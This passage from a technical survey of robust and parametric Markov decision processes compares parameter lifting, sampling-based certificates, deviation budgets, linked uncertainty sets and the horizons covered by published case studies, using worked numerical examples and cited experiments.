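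When there are several parameters, the numbers of pieces their ranges are split into multiply. If each of three parameters needs a hundred pieces, a full grid has a million cells. Even halving every range once splits a region with $n$ parameters into $2^n$ smaller ones, about a thousand for ten parameters and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

The total-variation limit described earlier gives a rough worst-case estimate of the number of cells needed. Suppose every transition has probability $p$ or $1-p$ for one of the parameters, and each parameter's range is 0.3 wide. To guarantee reachability bounds at most 0.1 wide within each cell over 1,000 steps, the cells must be about 0.0001 wide. That takes about 2,850 cells for one parameter, 8 million for two and 23 billion for three.

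The algorithm splits a region only where the result is inconclusive, and it can leave a parameter's range unsplit if the reachability probability always rises or always falls with that parameter. Heck and colleagues split at most four parameters at a time, which gives at most 16 new regions instead of the $2^n$ from splitting all $n$ parameters. Despite the computation this takes, they describe parameter lifting as the only method that currently works for anything beyond toy examples. The alternative is to give the equations to a general constraint solver.

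### Merging steps that share a parameter

Heck and colleagues reduce the number of splits by rewriting the chain before computing any intervals. Their big-step transformation replaces a stretch of the chain that has no loops and depends on only one parameter with direct transitions from the stretch's first state to the states where it ends.

In the three-event example, the first two events depend only on $p$. The transformation merges them into one transition with probability $p(1-p)$, which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. Multiplying the upper bound by the highest $q$ gives $0.25\times0.7=0.175$, the true maximum, so a single interval chain is now enough to prove that the probability is below 0.2. Merging the two tosses in each round also removes all the excess from the 300-round example, if the engineer counts rounds instead of steps.

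Sometimes the shared parameter appears on parallel branches instead of in successive steps. Suppose a commuter first learns the wind direction, which is equally likely to be good or bad for cycling. She then takes the bike with probability $p$ and the bus otherwise, whatever the wind. The bike is on time only in a good wind, and the bus is on time 40% of the time.

If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the probability of arriving on time. The adversary sends her by bus when the wind is good and by bike when it is bad, so she is on time with probability $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0=0.2$. But $p$ doesn't depend on the wind, so she can choose before learning the wind direction without changing her probability of arriving on time. The bike is then on time with probability 0.5 and the bus with probability 0.4. The parameter now appears at only one state,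 and the lower bound rises to 0.4, which is exact, while the upper bound falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

Heck and colleagues prove that the transformation never loosens the interval bounds. It keeps the different parameters in their original order along each path, because swapping them can make the bounds worse. It also leaves loops in place, so a parameter that recurs on a later pass may still need splitting.

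In the tests, the algorithm had to prove that the worst case found by gradient descent was within 0.00001 of the true worst case. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Parameters | Regions without merging | Regions with merging | Time without merging | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling controller | 18 | 2,288,977 | 1 | 256 s | 0.02 s |
| Protocol controller (nrp) | 100 | out of memory | 1 | – | 1 s |
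| Grid navigation with obstacles | 3 | 929 | 137 | 4.2 s | 0.08 s |
| Anonymity protocol | 2 | 10,429 | 6,241 | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Faulty circuit | 2 | 289 | 69 | 2.2 s | 519 s |
| Another grid model | 3 | 15,697 | 15,817 | 7.3 s | 11 s |
| File-transfer protocol | 4 | out of memory | out of memory | – | – |

The gains are largest when merging removes nearly all the conflicts between states, as in the first two rows. They also depend on the parameter region. For the refuelling controller with every parameter between 0.2 and 1, merging reduced the number of regions only from 99,553 to 32,753. In the circuit model, the merged transitions are very large polynomials, and computing their ranges takes far longer than the avoided splits would have.

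The older version of parameter lifting could not compute ranges for arbitrary polynomials. It required every transition probability to rise or fall steadily with each parameter, and it represented the adversary's options as a list of corners. For a state with 24 successors, that list took more than 32 GB of memory. The newer version uses interval chains and solved the same kind of problem with 32 successors in less than a second. On models that both versions can handle, the newer one takes about 1.5 times as long on average.

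It also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a design includes a certain component. In a power-management model with 16 such choices and two unknown probabilities, it checked all 65,536 designs together in 0.62 seconds by splitting the parameter region into 128 parts. Checking the designs one at a time took almost 12 minutes.

### Deadlines and continuous time

Merging preserves the probability of ever reaching the target but changes how many steps the system takes to get there, so it can't be applied directly to a question with a deadline. Splitting can, because robust value iteration can count the steps in each piece.

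*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) extends parameter lifting to deadlines in continuous time. A Markov automaton stays in some states for a random time, governed by a rate, and leaves others immediately after the controller picks an action. The parameters can affect both the rates and the transition probabilities.

The method divides the time $t$ until the deadline into short steps of length $\delta$ and treats the system as if at most one timed event could happen in each step. If $\lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the system leaves any state, the error is at most

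$$1-e^{-\lambda t}(1+\lambda\delta)^{t/\delta}\ \approx\ \tfrac12\lambda^2 t\,\delta.$$

Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $(\lambda t)^2/(2\epsilon)$ steps. With a maximum rate $\lambda$ of ten events per second and a deadline $t$ of five seconds, an error of 0.001 takes about 1.25 million steps. The experiments fit this formula. In a model with one parameter, making the error ten times smaller made the check take about ten times as long, and doubling the fastest rate made it take about four times as long.

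Splitting the parameter region reduces the error from the missing links between transitions but not the error from dividing time into steps. If the time-step error alone makes the result inconclusive, the engineer needs shorter steps.

Van de Glind and colleagues tried to divide the parameter regions of nine models, each with one or two parameters, into a part where a requirement holds and a part where it fails, with a time limit of 15 minutes. When the controller could choose its actions to meet the requirement, only the analysis of the one-parameter model finished, in under six minutes. In the others, between 0.7% and 35% of the region remained undecided. An older tool that doesn't divide time into steps can't handle models in which the controller makes choices, but it was much faster on a production-line model with no controller. It decided 99.9% of the region in 67 seconds, while the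 new method decided 73% in 15 minutes.

### Bounds for most parameter values

Parameter lifting gives a bound $\beta$ on the failure probability that holds for every value in the region:

$$V(\theta)\le\beta\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

The sampling-based guarantees described earlier cover only most values. With confidence $1-\eta$,

$$\Pr\big[V(\theta)>\beta\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is a new draw from the same distribution as the sampled values.

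The difference between these guarantees can be large over long horizons. Suppose a system fails if an event of probability $p$ happens 1,000 times in a row, and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The failure probability $p^{1000}$ is above one half only if $p$ is above 0.9993. If an engineer tests 1,000 values of $p$ drawn uniformly at random, there is an even chance that all of them give a failure probability below one half. Almost all values of $p$ do keep the failure probability below one half, but the worst-case failure probability is 1.

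The advantage of sampling is that its cost grows much more slowly with the number of parameters. Chi, Liu and colleagues compute the reachability probability at random parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results. The fitted polynomial comes with an error margin that holds for all but a small fraction of parameter values. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, give the number of samples that is enough for such a fit:

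$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\eta+\binom{n+d}{d}+1\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters and $d$ is the degree of the polynomial. For a quadratic fit with $\varepsilon=\eta=0.01$, this is about 2,300 samples for two parameters, 14,300 for ten and a million for a hundred. The formula doesn't say how large the error margin will be, however. If the true function has a sharp peak, a quadratic may fit it so badly that the margin is useless.

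### Certifying one policy for new conditions

In the drone example, Rickard and colleagues search for a single policy for all 200 sampled winds. Their algorithm starts with a policy that picks actions at random, then repeatedly finds the wind in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. The table compares the result with the interval model for three wind distributions.

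| Wind distribution | Success probability guaranteed by the interval model | Lowest success probability of the sampling-based policy in the 200 winds | Upper limit on the chance that a new wind gives a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.065 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| Mostly along one axis | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.440 |
| Mostly along the other axis | 0.050 | 0.444 | 0.163 |

The limits in the last column hold with 99.999% confidence. The policies fell short in 7% to 10% of newly drawn winds, much lower than these limits. The computation took 16 to 26 hours for each distribution, while the interval model took about four minutes.

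For the interval policies, the corresponding limit was 1, which guarantees nothing about new winds. The limit depends on how many of the sampled winds shaped the solution, and nearly all of them did, because nearly every wind gives the highest or lowest probability for some transition. Even so, the interval policies fell short of their low guarantees in at most 1.5% of new winds, and an engineer could certify them by testing them on a separate set of winds.

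Whether one policy has to work in all winds also matters. Rickard and colleagues compared their method with earlier work by Badings and coauthors that computes a separate policy for each wind. In uniform winds, the separate policies raised the lowest success probability to 0.301, but the drone has to know the wind before it takes off. When the researchers flew a policy chosen for one wind in another, it fell short of 0.301 about 75% of the time.

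When the sampled environments are known only from data, Schnitzer and colleagues train a policy on one set of environments and test it on another. They simulate up to a million runs in each test environment and use the data to build a separate interval MDP for each. These intervals can be narrow because they only have to cover the estimation error within one environment. A single interval MDP for all the environments would also have to cover the differences between them.

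The drone policy had a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.710 in each of 300 test environments, and the true minimum was 0.711. With 99% confidence, the chance that its success probability falls below 0.710 in a new environment is at most 2.7%. This limit would be about 1.5% if the researchers knew the 300 environments exactly, but it is higher to allow for a few of the interval models being wrong. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its success probability fell below 0.710 in 0.3% of them.

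The engineer can also ignore the worst few test environments, which raises the guaranteed success probability but also the risk that the actual probability falls below it. The upper bound on this risk rises to 5.2% if the worst five are ignored and 7.5% if the worst ten are.

For a single flight in a randomly drawn environment, the drone succeeds with probability at least $0.973\times0.71$, or about 0.69, which is the product of the two parts of the guarantee. This average is less reassuring for a fleet that flies in the same wind, because unfavorable wind affects every drone at once.

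### If the formulas are wrong

Parameter lifting assumes that the formulas linking the transitions are correct. In the three-event example, suppose the second event really has probability $1.1-p$ instead of $1-p$. At $p=0.55$ and $q=0.7$, the system then reaches its target with probability 0.212, although the engineer concluded from the formula $1-p$ that the probability is below 0.2. The interval bound of 0.294 still holds, because the second event's true probability of 0.55 is within its interval.

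The method also assumes that each parameter stays constant during a run. If $p$ changes between the first two events, the true probability can be as high as the interval bound. None of the smaller regions covers this case, because each allows only a narrow range of $p$ for the whole run.

Sampling-based guarantees make different assumptions. Schnitzer and colleagues estimate each environment's transition probabilities from data, so they don't need formulas for them. If two transitions are known to have the same probability, pooling their observations gives narrower intervals, but the guarantee then depends on the probabilities being equal. The guarantee also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Chi, Turrini and colleagues use a uniform distribution in their experiments and point out that it isn't based on measurements of real operating conditions.

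An engineer who thinks a formula is only approximately correct can add a parameter for its error. Suppose the second event has probability $1-p+e$, where $e$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The highest probability of reaching the target is then 0.193, which is still below 0.2 and much lower than the interval bound. However, each error parameter makes the region harder to search, and giving every transition its own error parameter with a wide enough range would recreate the interval model.

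## What is gained by limiting the adversary's total deviation?

Giving every transition its own error parameter recreates the interval model, because all the errors can take their worst values at once. Limiting the adversary's total deviation from the nominal model prevents this without a formula linking the transitions. The limit can apply to the number of deviations or to their combined size.

### A budget of deviations

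Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the adversary deviate from the nominal model in at most $D$ steps of each run. In those steps, it may choose any distribution from the credal set.

To keep track of the budget, the recursion adds the number of deviations left, $d$, to the state. Let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution at state $s$ under the policy's action $a$. Outside the target, the upper bound with $k$ steps left is

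$$\overline V_k(s,d)=\max\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,\overline V_{k-1}(s',d),\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\overline V_{k-1}(s',d-1)\Big\}.$$

The adversary either follows the nominal model and keeps its budget, or deviates and has one fewer deviation left. Once $d=0$, it must follow the nominal model. The recursion stores $D+1$ values for each state, so a budget of ten takes about eleven times the work of ordinary robust value iteration.

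Take the leak with a nominal failure rate of 0.0001 per step, an upper limit of 0.001 and a horizon of 1,000 steps. With ten deviations allowed, the upper bound is

$$1-0.9999^{990}\times0.999^{10}\approx0.103,$$

compared with 0.632 without a budget.

| Deviations allowed | Upper bound after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.173 |
| 500 | 0.423 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |

If the lower limit is zero, a minimising adversary with ten deviations can reduce the failure probability only to 0.094, so the width is about 0.009.

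A fixed budget also stops the adversary's influence from growing with the horizon. Suppose that at every state, each allowed distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one in total variation. The earlier argument for the general limit on the width, which used two copies of the system, still applies, but the copies can now separate only at the steps where the adversary deviates, and there are at most $D$ of these. Both bounds therefore lie within $1-(1-\varepsilon)^D$ of the nominal failure probability, however long the horizon is.

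In the random walk with ends 50 steps away and a nominal up-probability of 0.5, each deviation to 0.51 moves the walk up by 0.02 positions on average. Each position higher raises the chance of reaching the top by 0.01, so ten deviations add 0.002. With a budget of ten deviations, the bounds are therefore 0.498 and 0.502, compared with 0.12 and 0.88 without a budget.

### What the controller has to observe

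If the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the controller doesn't need to know how many deviations have occurred. If the recursion also optimises the policy, the best action usually depends on $d$, so the controller has to count deviations as they happen.

Suppose a helicopter flight has two legs and the adversary may cause one storm. The first leg fails with probability 0.1 in normal weather and 0.3 in a storm. For the second leg, the pilot can take a short route, which never fails in normal weather but fails with probability 0.5 in a storm, or a long route, which fails with probability 0.2 in any weather.

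A pilot who knows whether the storm has happened takes the short route if it has and the long route if it hasn't. This guarantees a probability of arrival of 0.70, the smaller of $0.7\times1$ and $0.9\times0.8$. A pilot who can't tell can guarantee only 0.61, by taking the short route with probability 0.39.

Mannor and colleagues write that the controller can recognise a deviation either through an outside signal, such as a storm or a market crash, or because the outcome is very unlikely under the nominal model. In the second case they suggest allowing the adversary one or two extra deviations, since the nominal model can occasionally produce such an outcome too. Grand-Clément points out that a controller in a standard robust MDP sees only states and actions, so it usually can't tell which distribution produced a transition.

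### When a budget is justified

If the true failure rate is 0.001 at every step, the system fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.632, and the bound of 0.103 is false. The true rate is within its interval, but the system deviates from the nominal model 1,000 times instead of ten.

Mannor and colleagues justify the budget with a theorem about independent deviations. If each step deviates independently of the others, and the expected number of deviations is $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is at most

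$$m+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For a budget of ten to hold with 95% probability, this formula requires $m$ to be about 4. Over 1,000 steps, that allows a deviation probability of about 0.004 per step.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about a single constant, which the engineer estimated once and which applies at every step. If the estimate is too low, it is too low at all 1,000 steps. The confidence level doesn't measure how often the system deviates. An engineer who misread 95% confidence as a 5% chance of deviation at each step would get a budget of 68 and an upper bound of 0.149, which is also false when the rate is always 0.001.

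The budget of ten assumes that the failure rate averages at most 0.000109 over the run. If the true rate is 0.0001, showing with 95% confidence that it is below this average takes roughly 3.5 million trials, compared with 3,000 to show that it is below the upper limit of 0.001.

Even when deviations are independent and rare, a budget may not be the best way to use that knowledge. If each step deviates with probability 0.004 regardless of earlier steps, the next-state distribution is always a mixture, with 99.6% weight on the nominal distribution and 0.4% on one the adversary chooses. These mixtures form a rectangular set, so ordinary robust value iteration works. It gives an upper bound of 0.098 for the leak, without assuming that the number of deviations stays within a budget.

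A budget is easier to justify when something enforces it. For example, an operator might end a mission as soon as the helicopter has met ten storms. The engineer then doesn't need to know how likely storms are or whether they come in clusters.

Mannor and colleagues tested budgets on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day and 20 on a rush day. When the budget was close to the expected number of rushes, the resulting policy earned about as much as the best policy for the true rush probability. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse. The simulation drew rushes independently each day, as the theorem assumes, and measured average earnings, so it doesn't test whether a budget gives valid bounds when the nominal model is wrong.

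The same paper extends the budget to small deviations, so raising the failure rate a tenth of the way from 0.0001 to 0.001 uses a tenth of a unit. This suits systems that drift slightly all the time, but it doesn't tighten the bound for a rate that is always 0.001, which still uses 1,000 units.

The engineer can also limit the number of states, rather than steps, with wrong probabilities. A static adversary then chooses those states and their probabilities before the run starts. The leak has only one safe state, so a budget of one allows a rate of 0.001 at every step, and the bound returns to 0.632. Counting states suits estimation errors better, but Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if each state's credal set is a line segment.

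### k-rectangular sets

A budget links the adversary's choices at different states, and the recursion can handle this link if it also tracks a little information about the past. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalised the idea to other links. In Grand-Clément's presentation, the horizon is finite, the system visits each state at most once, and the adversary's choices at some states may restrict its choices at others. An uncertainty set is $k$-rectangular if, for every group of states, the different ways of fixing the choices elsewhere produce at most $k$ different sets of options for that group.

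A rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices never restrict later ones. A budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, because only the number already used matters. The recursion labels each state with the adversary's remaining options, so the enlarged model has at most $k$ times as many states.

For some links, $k$ is very large. With a list of ten candidate models, the label has to record which ones are still consistent with the adversary's choices, which can require up to $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ combinations. In the rounds of heads and tails, every value of $p$ leaves a different option for the probability of tails, so no finite $k$ is enough.

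The recursion also enforces the link only within each run. If the system can go to either of two states and the budget allows one deviation, the adversary can wait to see which state the system reaches and deviate there. For the parcel with exactly one faulty warehouse, $k$ is only 3, but the adversary can still put the fault wherever the parcel goes, so the upper bound stays at 0.993 instead of falling to 0.497.

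Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend $k$-rectangular sets to infinite horizons, where the system has to revisit states. The simpler budget does extend to infinite horizons, at least for discounted rewards, because the recursion requires only a count of deviations.

### One ball around the whole model

Counting deviations doesn't suit estimation errors, which are usually small but present at almost every transition. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the combined size of all the errors. For the $L_2$ norm, their uncertainty set contains every model $P$ that satisfies

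$$\sum_{s,a,s'}\big(P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')\big)^2\le\beta^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model and $\beta$ is the radius of the ball. A large error at one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere, so the set is linked.

They split this ball into rectangular sets, one for each way the adversary can divide its allowance. A division gives each state and action a radius $b(s,a)$, with $\sum b(s,a)^2\le\beta^2$. Once these radii are fixed, the errors at one state no longer limit the errors at another. The ball is the union of these rectangular sets, so its worst case is the worst over all of them. There are infinitely many sets, but each has a simple kind of worst model.

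In that model, the adversary moves probability in the same direction $k$ at every state and action, away from the same successors and towards the same others. Only the amount varies, in proportion to $b(s,a)$. For a fixed policy and a discount factor $\gamma$, the adversary reduces the expected reward by

$$\max_{b,k}\ \frac{\gamma\,(k\cdot v)\,(d\cdot b)}{1+\gamma\,k\cdot v_b}.$$

Here $v$ contains the nominal value of each state, and $d$ the expected discounted number of visits to it. The product $d\cdot b$ is large when the adversary puts its allowance where the system spends most of its time, and $k\cdot v$ is large when the shift moves probability away from valuable states. The vector $v_b$ gives the total discounted allowance the system will encounter starting from each state, and the denominator corrects for the shift's effect on where the system goes.

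The algorithm finds this loss by binary search. It guesses a loss $\lambda$ and checks whether some $b$ and $k$ achieve more, which means checking whether

$$\max_{b,k}\ \gamma\big[(k\cdot v)(d\cdot b)-\lambda\,k\cdot v_b\big]>\lambda.$$

If so, the true loss is larger than the guess. Each check halves the remaining range, so 20 checks narrow it by a factor of about a million.

For the $L_2$ norm, each check requires solving a difficult maximisation problem, which Kumar and colleagues solve only approximately, using eigenvectors. In a test on a random problem with 1,000 unknowns, their method reached 51.6 in 0.17 seconds, while a general numerical optimiser reached 54.3 in 314 seconds. Underestimating the maximum can make the computed loss too small and the guarantee too optimistic. An engineer who needs a valid bound could instead use the largest singular value of the problem's matrix, which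 is easy to compute and never below the true maximum. By their analysis, it is at most about 41% above the value the eigenvector method finds.

The problem is easier for the $L_1$ norm, which adds up absolute errors instead of squares. The function to maximise is then convex in how the allowance is divided, so its maximum is at a corner, where one state-action pair gets all of it. The algorithm can therefore try each pair in turn. In *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, the published version of the work, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe their method for this norm as the first to evaluate a policy on a linked set of this kind in polynomial time.

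*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) gives fast algorithms for rectangular sets with the $L_1$ norm and with the $L_\infty$ norm, which limits the largest single error. It also proves hardness results for rectangular sets with some other norms, so splitting a ball into rectangular sets doesn't make the problem easy for every norm.

Kumar and colleagues tested several methods by giving each the same amount of time to find the worst model for a fixed policy. Their binary search found much worse models than random sampling. The numerical optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. The models were random and had a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the effective horizon about ten steps. The results therefore don't show how much a ball narrows reachability bounds over thousands of steps.

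The method also requires a radius small enough that no model in the ball has a negative probability. If some state has a nominal failure rate of 0.0001, the radius can be at most about 0.00014. If a transition is impossible in the nominal model, no positive radius works unless the engineer fixes that transition's probability at zero. Most transitions in a typical reachability model are impossible, so the method would need this restriction as well as a version without discounting.

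### What 95% coverage means for a thousand errors

Kumar and colleagues argue for balls over cubes by comparing their volumes. In high dimensions, nearly all of a cube's volume lies outside the largest ball that fits inside it, near the corners, where many errors are large at once. They consider models in that region very unlikely. However, the bound depends on how far the set extends in the direction that makes failure more likely, not on the set's volume. A fair comparison must also give both sets the same probability of containing the true model.

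Suppose a system passes once through each of 1,000 states, and an engineer estimates a failure rate of 0.0001 in each state from separate data. With about a million trials per state, the errors are independent and approximately normal, with standard deviation $s=0.00001$. The probability of failure depends almost entirely on the sum of the 1,000 rates, so the worst case depends on the largest total error the uncertainty set allows.

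| Set with 95% coverage | Largest total error | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| A separate interval for each state | 4,060$s$ | 0.1311 |
| At most 70 errors above 1.96$s$, none above 4.21$s$ | 2,120$s$ | 0.1141 |
| A joint ball | 1,037$s$ | 0.1045 |
| An interval for the sum alone | 62$s$ | 0.0957 |

For all 1,000 separate intervals to contain their true values at once, each must extend about $4.06s$ either side of its estimate. The adversary can then choose the upper limit of every interval, because the intervals allow any combination of individual errors within them.

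The set with at most 70 large errors is a budget over states. On average, 50 of the 1,000 errors exceed $1.96s$ in size. By the theorem on independent deviations, at most 70 do with 97.5% confidence, and with the same confidence none exceeds $4.21s$. Here the budget does follow from confidence intervals, because the system visits each state only once and the estimates come from separate data.

A ball with 95% coverage has a radius of $32.8s$, much larger than the $4.06s$ half-width of each separate interval, because 1,000 typical errors have a combined length of about $\sqrt{1000}\,s$, or $31.6s$. A ball small enough to fit inside the cube formed by those intervals would almost never contain the true model. At the worst point in the larger ball, every state has an error of $1.04s$ in the same direction. An error of that size is ordinary in any one state, but independent errors would almost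 never all have the same direction.

The interval for the sum accounts for the cancellation. The standard deviation of the sum is $31.6s$, so an interval of 1.96 standard deviations extends $62s$ on either side. It covers only this sum, so if the engineer later wants to know the chance of failing in the first 500 states, they need a separate interval.

For quantities that depend on only a few transitions, the ball gives looser bounds than separate intervals. It allows an error of $32.8s$ in a single state, compared with $4.06s$ for separate intervals. The sum of $m$ errors can reach $32.8\sqrt m\,s$ with the ball and $4.06\,m\,s$ with separate intervals, so the ball is tighter only when $m$ is more than about 65.

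None of these sets helps if a system spends all 1,000 steps in the same state, because a single error then counts 1,000 times. Its 95% interval allows a total error of $1{,}960s$, about 32 times as much as the interval for the sum of independent errors. Errors at different states can also fail to cancel, for example if the engineer measured all the failure rates with the same faulty sensor.

Statistical theory often leads to joint sets even when the states have no physical connection. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives confidence regions based on maximum likelihood as an example of inherently non-rectangular sets. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023) note that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often non-rectangular. They propose a randomised search for the worst model.

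An interval for the final quantity alone would avoid the need for a joint set, but in most models the engineer doesn't know in advance which weighted sum of errors to cover. An error's weight depends on how often the system visits the state and on how much the successors' failure probabilities differ, and both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Calculating the weights from the nominal model gives a useful approximation when the errors are small, but not a guarantee.

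### Sets fitted to the values

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses part of this idea while keeping the set rectangular. An ordinary confidence region contains the true distribution, so the worst average over it is no higher than the true average, whatever the successor values are. But to prove a lower bound on a policy's reward, the engineer only needs this to hold at each state and action for the successor values that the recursion computes.

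The method starts from a Bayesian model, which combines prior knowledge with the data to give a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities $p$. For given successor values $v$, it finds a number $g$ that the true average $p\cdot v$ exceeds with high probability. The credal set is safe for $v$ if it contains at least one distribution that gives $v$ an average of $g$ or less, even if it doesn't contain the true distribution.

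The values and the sets depend on each other, so the algorithm solves the robust MDP and checks whether the current sets are safe for the resulting values. If they are not, it enlarges the sets to cover those values too and repeats the process until the check succeeds. The check may never succeed, in which case the engineer can use ordinary Bayesian regions wherever it still fails.

The gain can be large when a state has many successors. The standard $L_1$ confidence region has to protect against every ordering of the successors' values, so its radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. Petrik and Russell show that a much smaller region is enough if the engineer knows the order in advance. For a model with 100 states and one action, their formulas give a radius about 2.5 times smaller at 95% confidence.

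The fitted sets were tested on a single step with five successors, worth 1 to 5. A method with 95% confidence should give a bound that is too high in about 5% of datasets. Across 200 simulated datasets, the fitted sets did so in about 5%, but the ordinary confidence regions never did, so those regions were wider than necessary.

But fitting the sets state by state doesn't let errors at different states cancel. In the example with 1,000 states, each state has only two successors, failure and the next state, so there is only one probability to bound at each state. A fitted set only has to protect against errors in the harmful direction, which reduces the largest total error from $4{,}060s$ to about $3{,}890s$, still far above the $62s$ for the sum alone. In Petrik and Russell's tests on complete MDPs, the fitted sets gave tighter bounds than the confidence regions. None of the bounds was too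 high, though, so even the fitted sets were more cautious than 95% confidence requires.

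## How far ahead do published guarantees reach?

In case studies of vehicles, buildings and robots, guarantees with a deadline typically cover 7 to 40 steps. Other guarantees have no deadline, but they are informative mainly when every run ends in a goal or a failure.

### A vehicle with 40 steps to reach its goal

In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022) planned routes for a simulated vehicle that had 40 steps to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They divided a unit square into 1,600 regions. The distribution of the noise in the vehicle's motion was unknown, and the planner had only ten samples from it.

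The uncertainty set contains every noise distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sampled one. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Here it is the root mean square of the distance moved, so moving 1% of the probability by 0.05 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.005. The credal sets are still separate for each state and action, so robust value iteration remains exact.

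With an allowance of 0.005, the average width over all regions was 0.05. An interval MDP for the same system and allowance gave an average width of 0.83, and its policy failed to get the vehicle to the goal.

A rough calculation shows why the intervals do so badly. With an allowance of 0.005, at most 0.25% of the probability can move by 0.1 or more. An interval model must allow any single region at that distance to receive the full 0.25%. About 150 regions lie between 0.1 and 0.2 away, and the adversary can give each of them its maximum at once, moving about 17% of the probability in a single step.

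The better bounds took 76 seconds to compute instead of 4. The table shows the results for this vehicle and two other systems.

| System | States | Horizon | Set | Allowance | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1,601 | 40 | Intervals | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 1,601 | 40 | Wasserstein | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Vehicle | 1,601 | 40 | Wasserstein | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| Vehicle | 1,601 | 40 | Wasserstein | 0.015 | 0.33 |
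| Nonlinear system | 1,601 | 15 | Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Linear system, weak noise | 3,601 | Infinite | Wasserstein | 0.0127 | 0.13 |
| Linear system, strong noise | 3,601 | Infinite | Wasserstein | 0.0013 | 0.47 |

Gracia and colleagues chose the allowance by hand, so the width of 0.05 doesn't show that ten samples are enough for a tight guarantee. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. For the noise in this example, the mean of ten samples is off by more than the allowance of 0.005 in about 19% of datasets, so the set excludes the true distribution at least that often. The comparison with intervals is still fair because both models use the same allowance.

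### Case studies without a deadline

The linear system in the last two rows of the table has no deadline, but its runs can end at a goal or in an unsafe region. In simulations, it reached the goal almost every time with weak noise and in about 80% of runs with strong noise. Gracia and colleagues attribute the wider bounds in the strong-noise case to the stronger noise, even though the allowance was ten times smaller.

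*IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) presents software that builds interval MDPs from continuous systems and solves them over an infinite horizon. It uses intervals because the error bound for an ordinary finite MDP grows with the horizon, so it becomes useless when the horizon is infinite. Interval bounds always stay between 0 and 1, but they can still widen to cover that whole range.

| System | States | Requirement | Can a run end safely? |
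|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in 2 dimensions | 441 or 1,681 | Reach a goal, in some versions avoiding an obstacle | Yes, at the goal |
| Vehicle in 3 dimensions | 7,938 | Reach a goal and avoid an obstacle | Yes, at the goal |
| Room temperatures, 3 and 5 dimensions | 9,261 and 7,776 | Stay in range forever | No |
| Building automation, 4 and 7 dimensions | 1,225 and 107,163 | Stay in range forever | No |
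| Test system in 14 dimensions | 16,384 | Stay in range forever | No |

The bounds for the robot and the vehicle can be informative because the model assumes the system never leaves the goal once it arrives. In the other cases, the noise is Gaussian and the range is bounded, so the range contains no closed set and the true probability of staying in it forever is 0.

Wooding and Lavaei note that the lower and upper bounds for such requirements often converge to 0 and 1, or both to 0. In exact arithmetic both would be 0 here, because every cell has a positive lower limit on the probability of leaving the range. But that limit can be extremely small. If the software rounds it down to zero, the model includes a system that never leaves, so the upper bound on safety stays at 1.

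An infinite horizon adds little for the 14-dimensional system. Each step multiplies every coordinate by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times a random disturbance, and all 14 coordinates must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If the disturbances are independent and standard normal, the system stays in range for one step with probability at most 0.84, even from the centre. It therefore stays in range for ten steps with probability at most 0.17 and for 30 steps with probability at most about 0.005.

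A controller for a short deadline can also be much easier to compute. For the four-dimensional building, the software found a controller for ten steps in about 15 seconds, but hadn't finished the infinite-horizon problem after 24 hours. The paper reports running times and memory use for these cases but not the bounds, so readers can't judge how informative the bounds are.

### Models learned from data

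When intervals come from samples, the guarantee can depend sharply on the amount of data, as in the earlier comparison of factored and ordinary interval models of a vehicle. More data can also help determine which transitions exist. Bahmani and colleagues show that under one set of assumptions, the engineer can choose the number of sampled trajectories so that every transition probability is either exactly zero or has a positive lower bound. The resulting model is stable, but this result depends partly on the assumptions, because samples alone can't rule out a transition.

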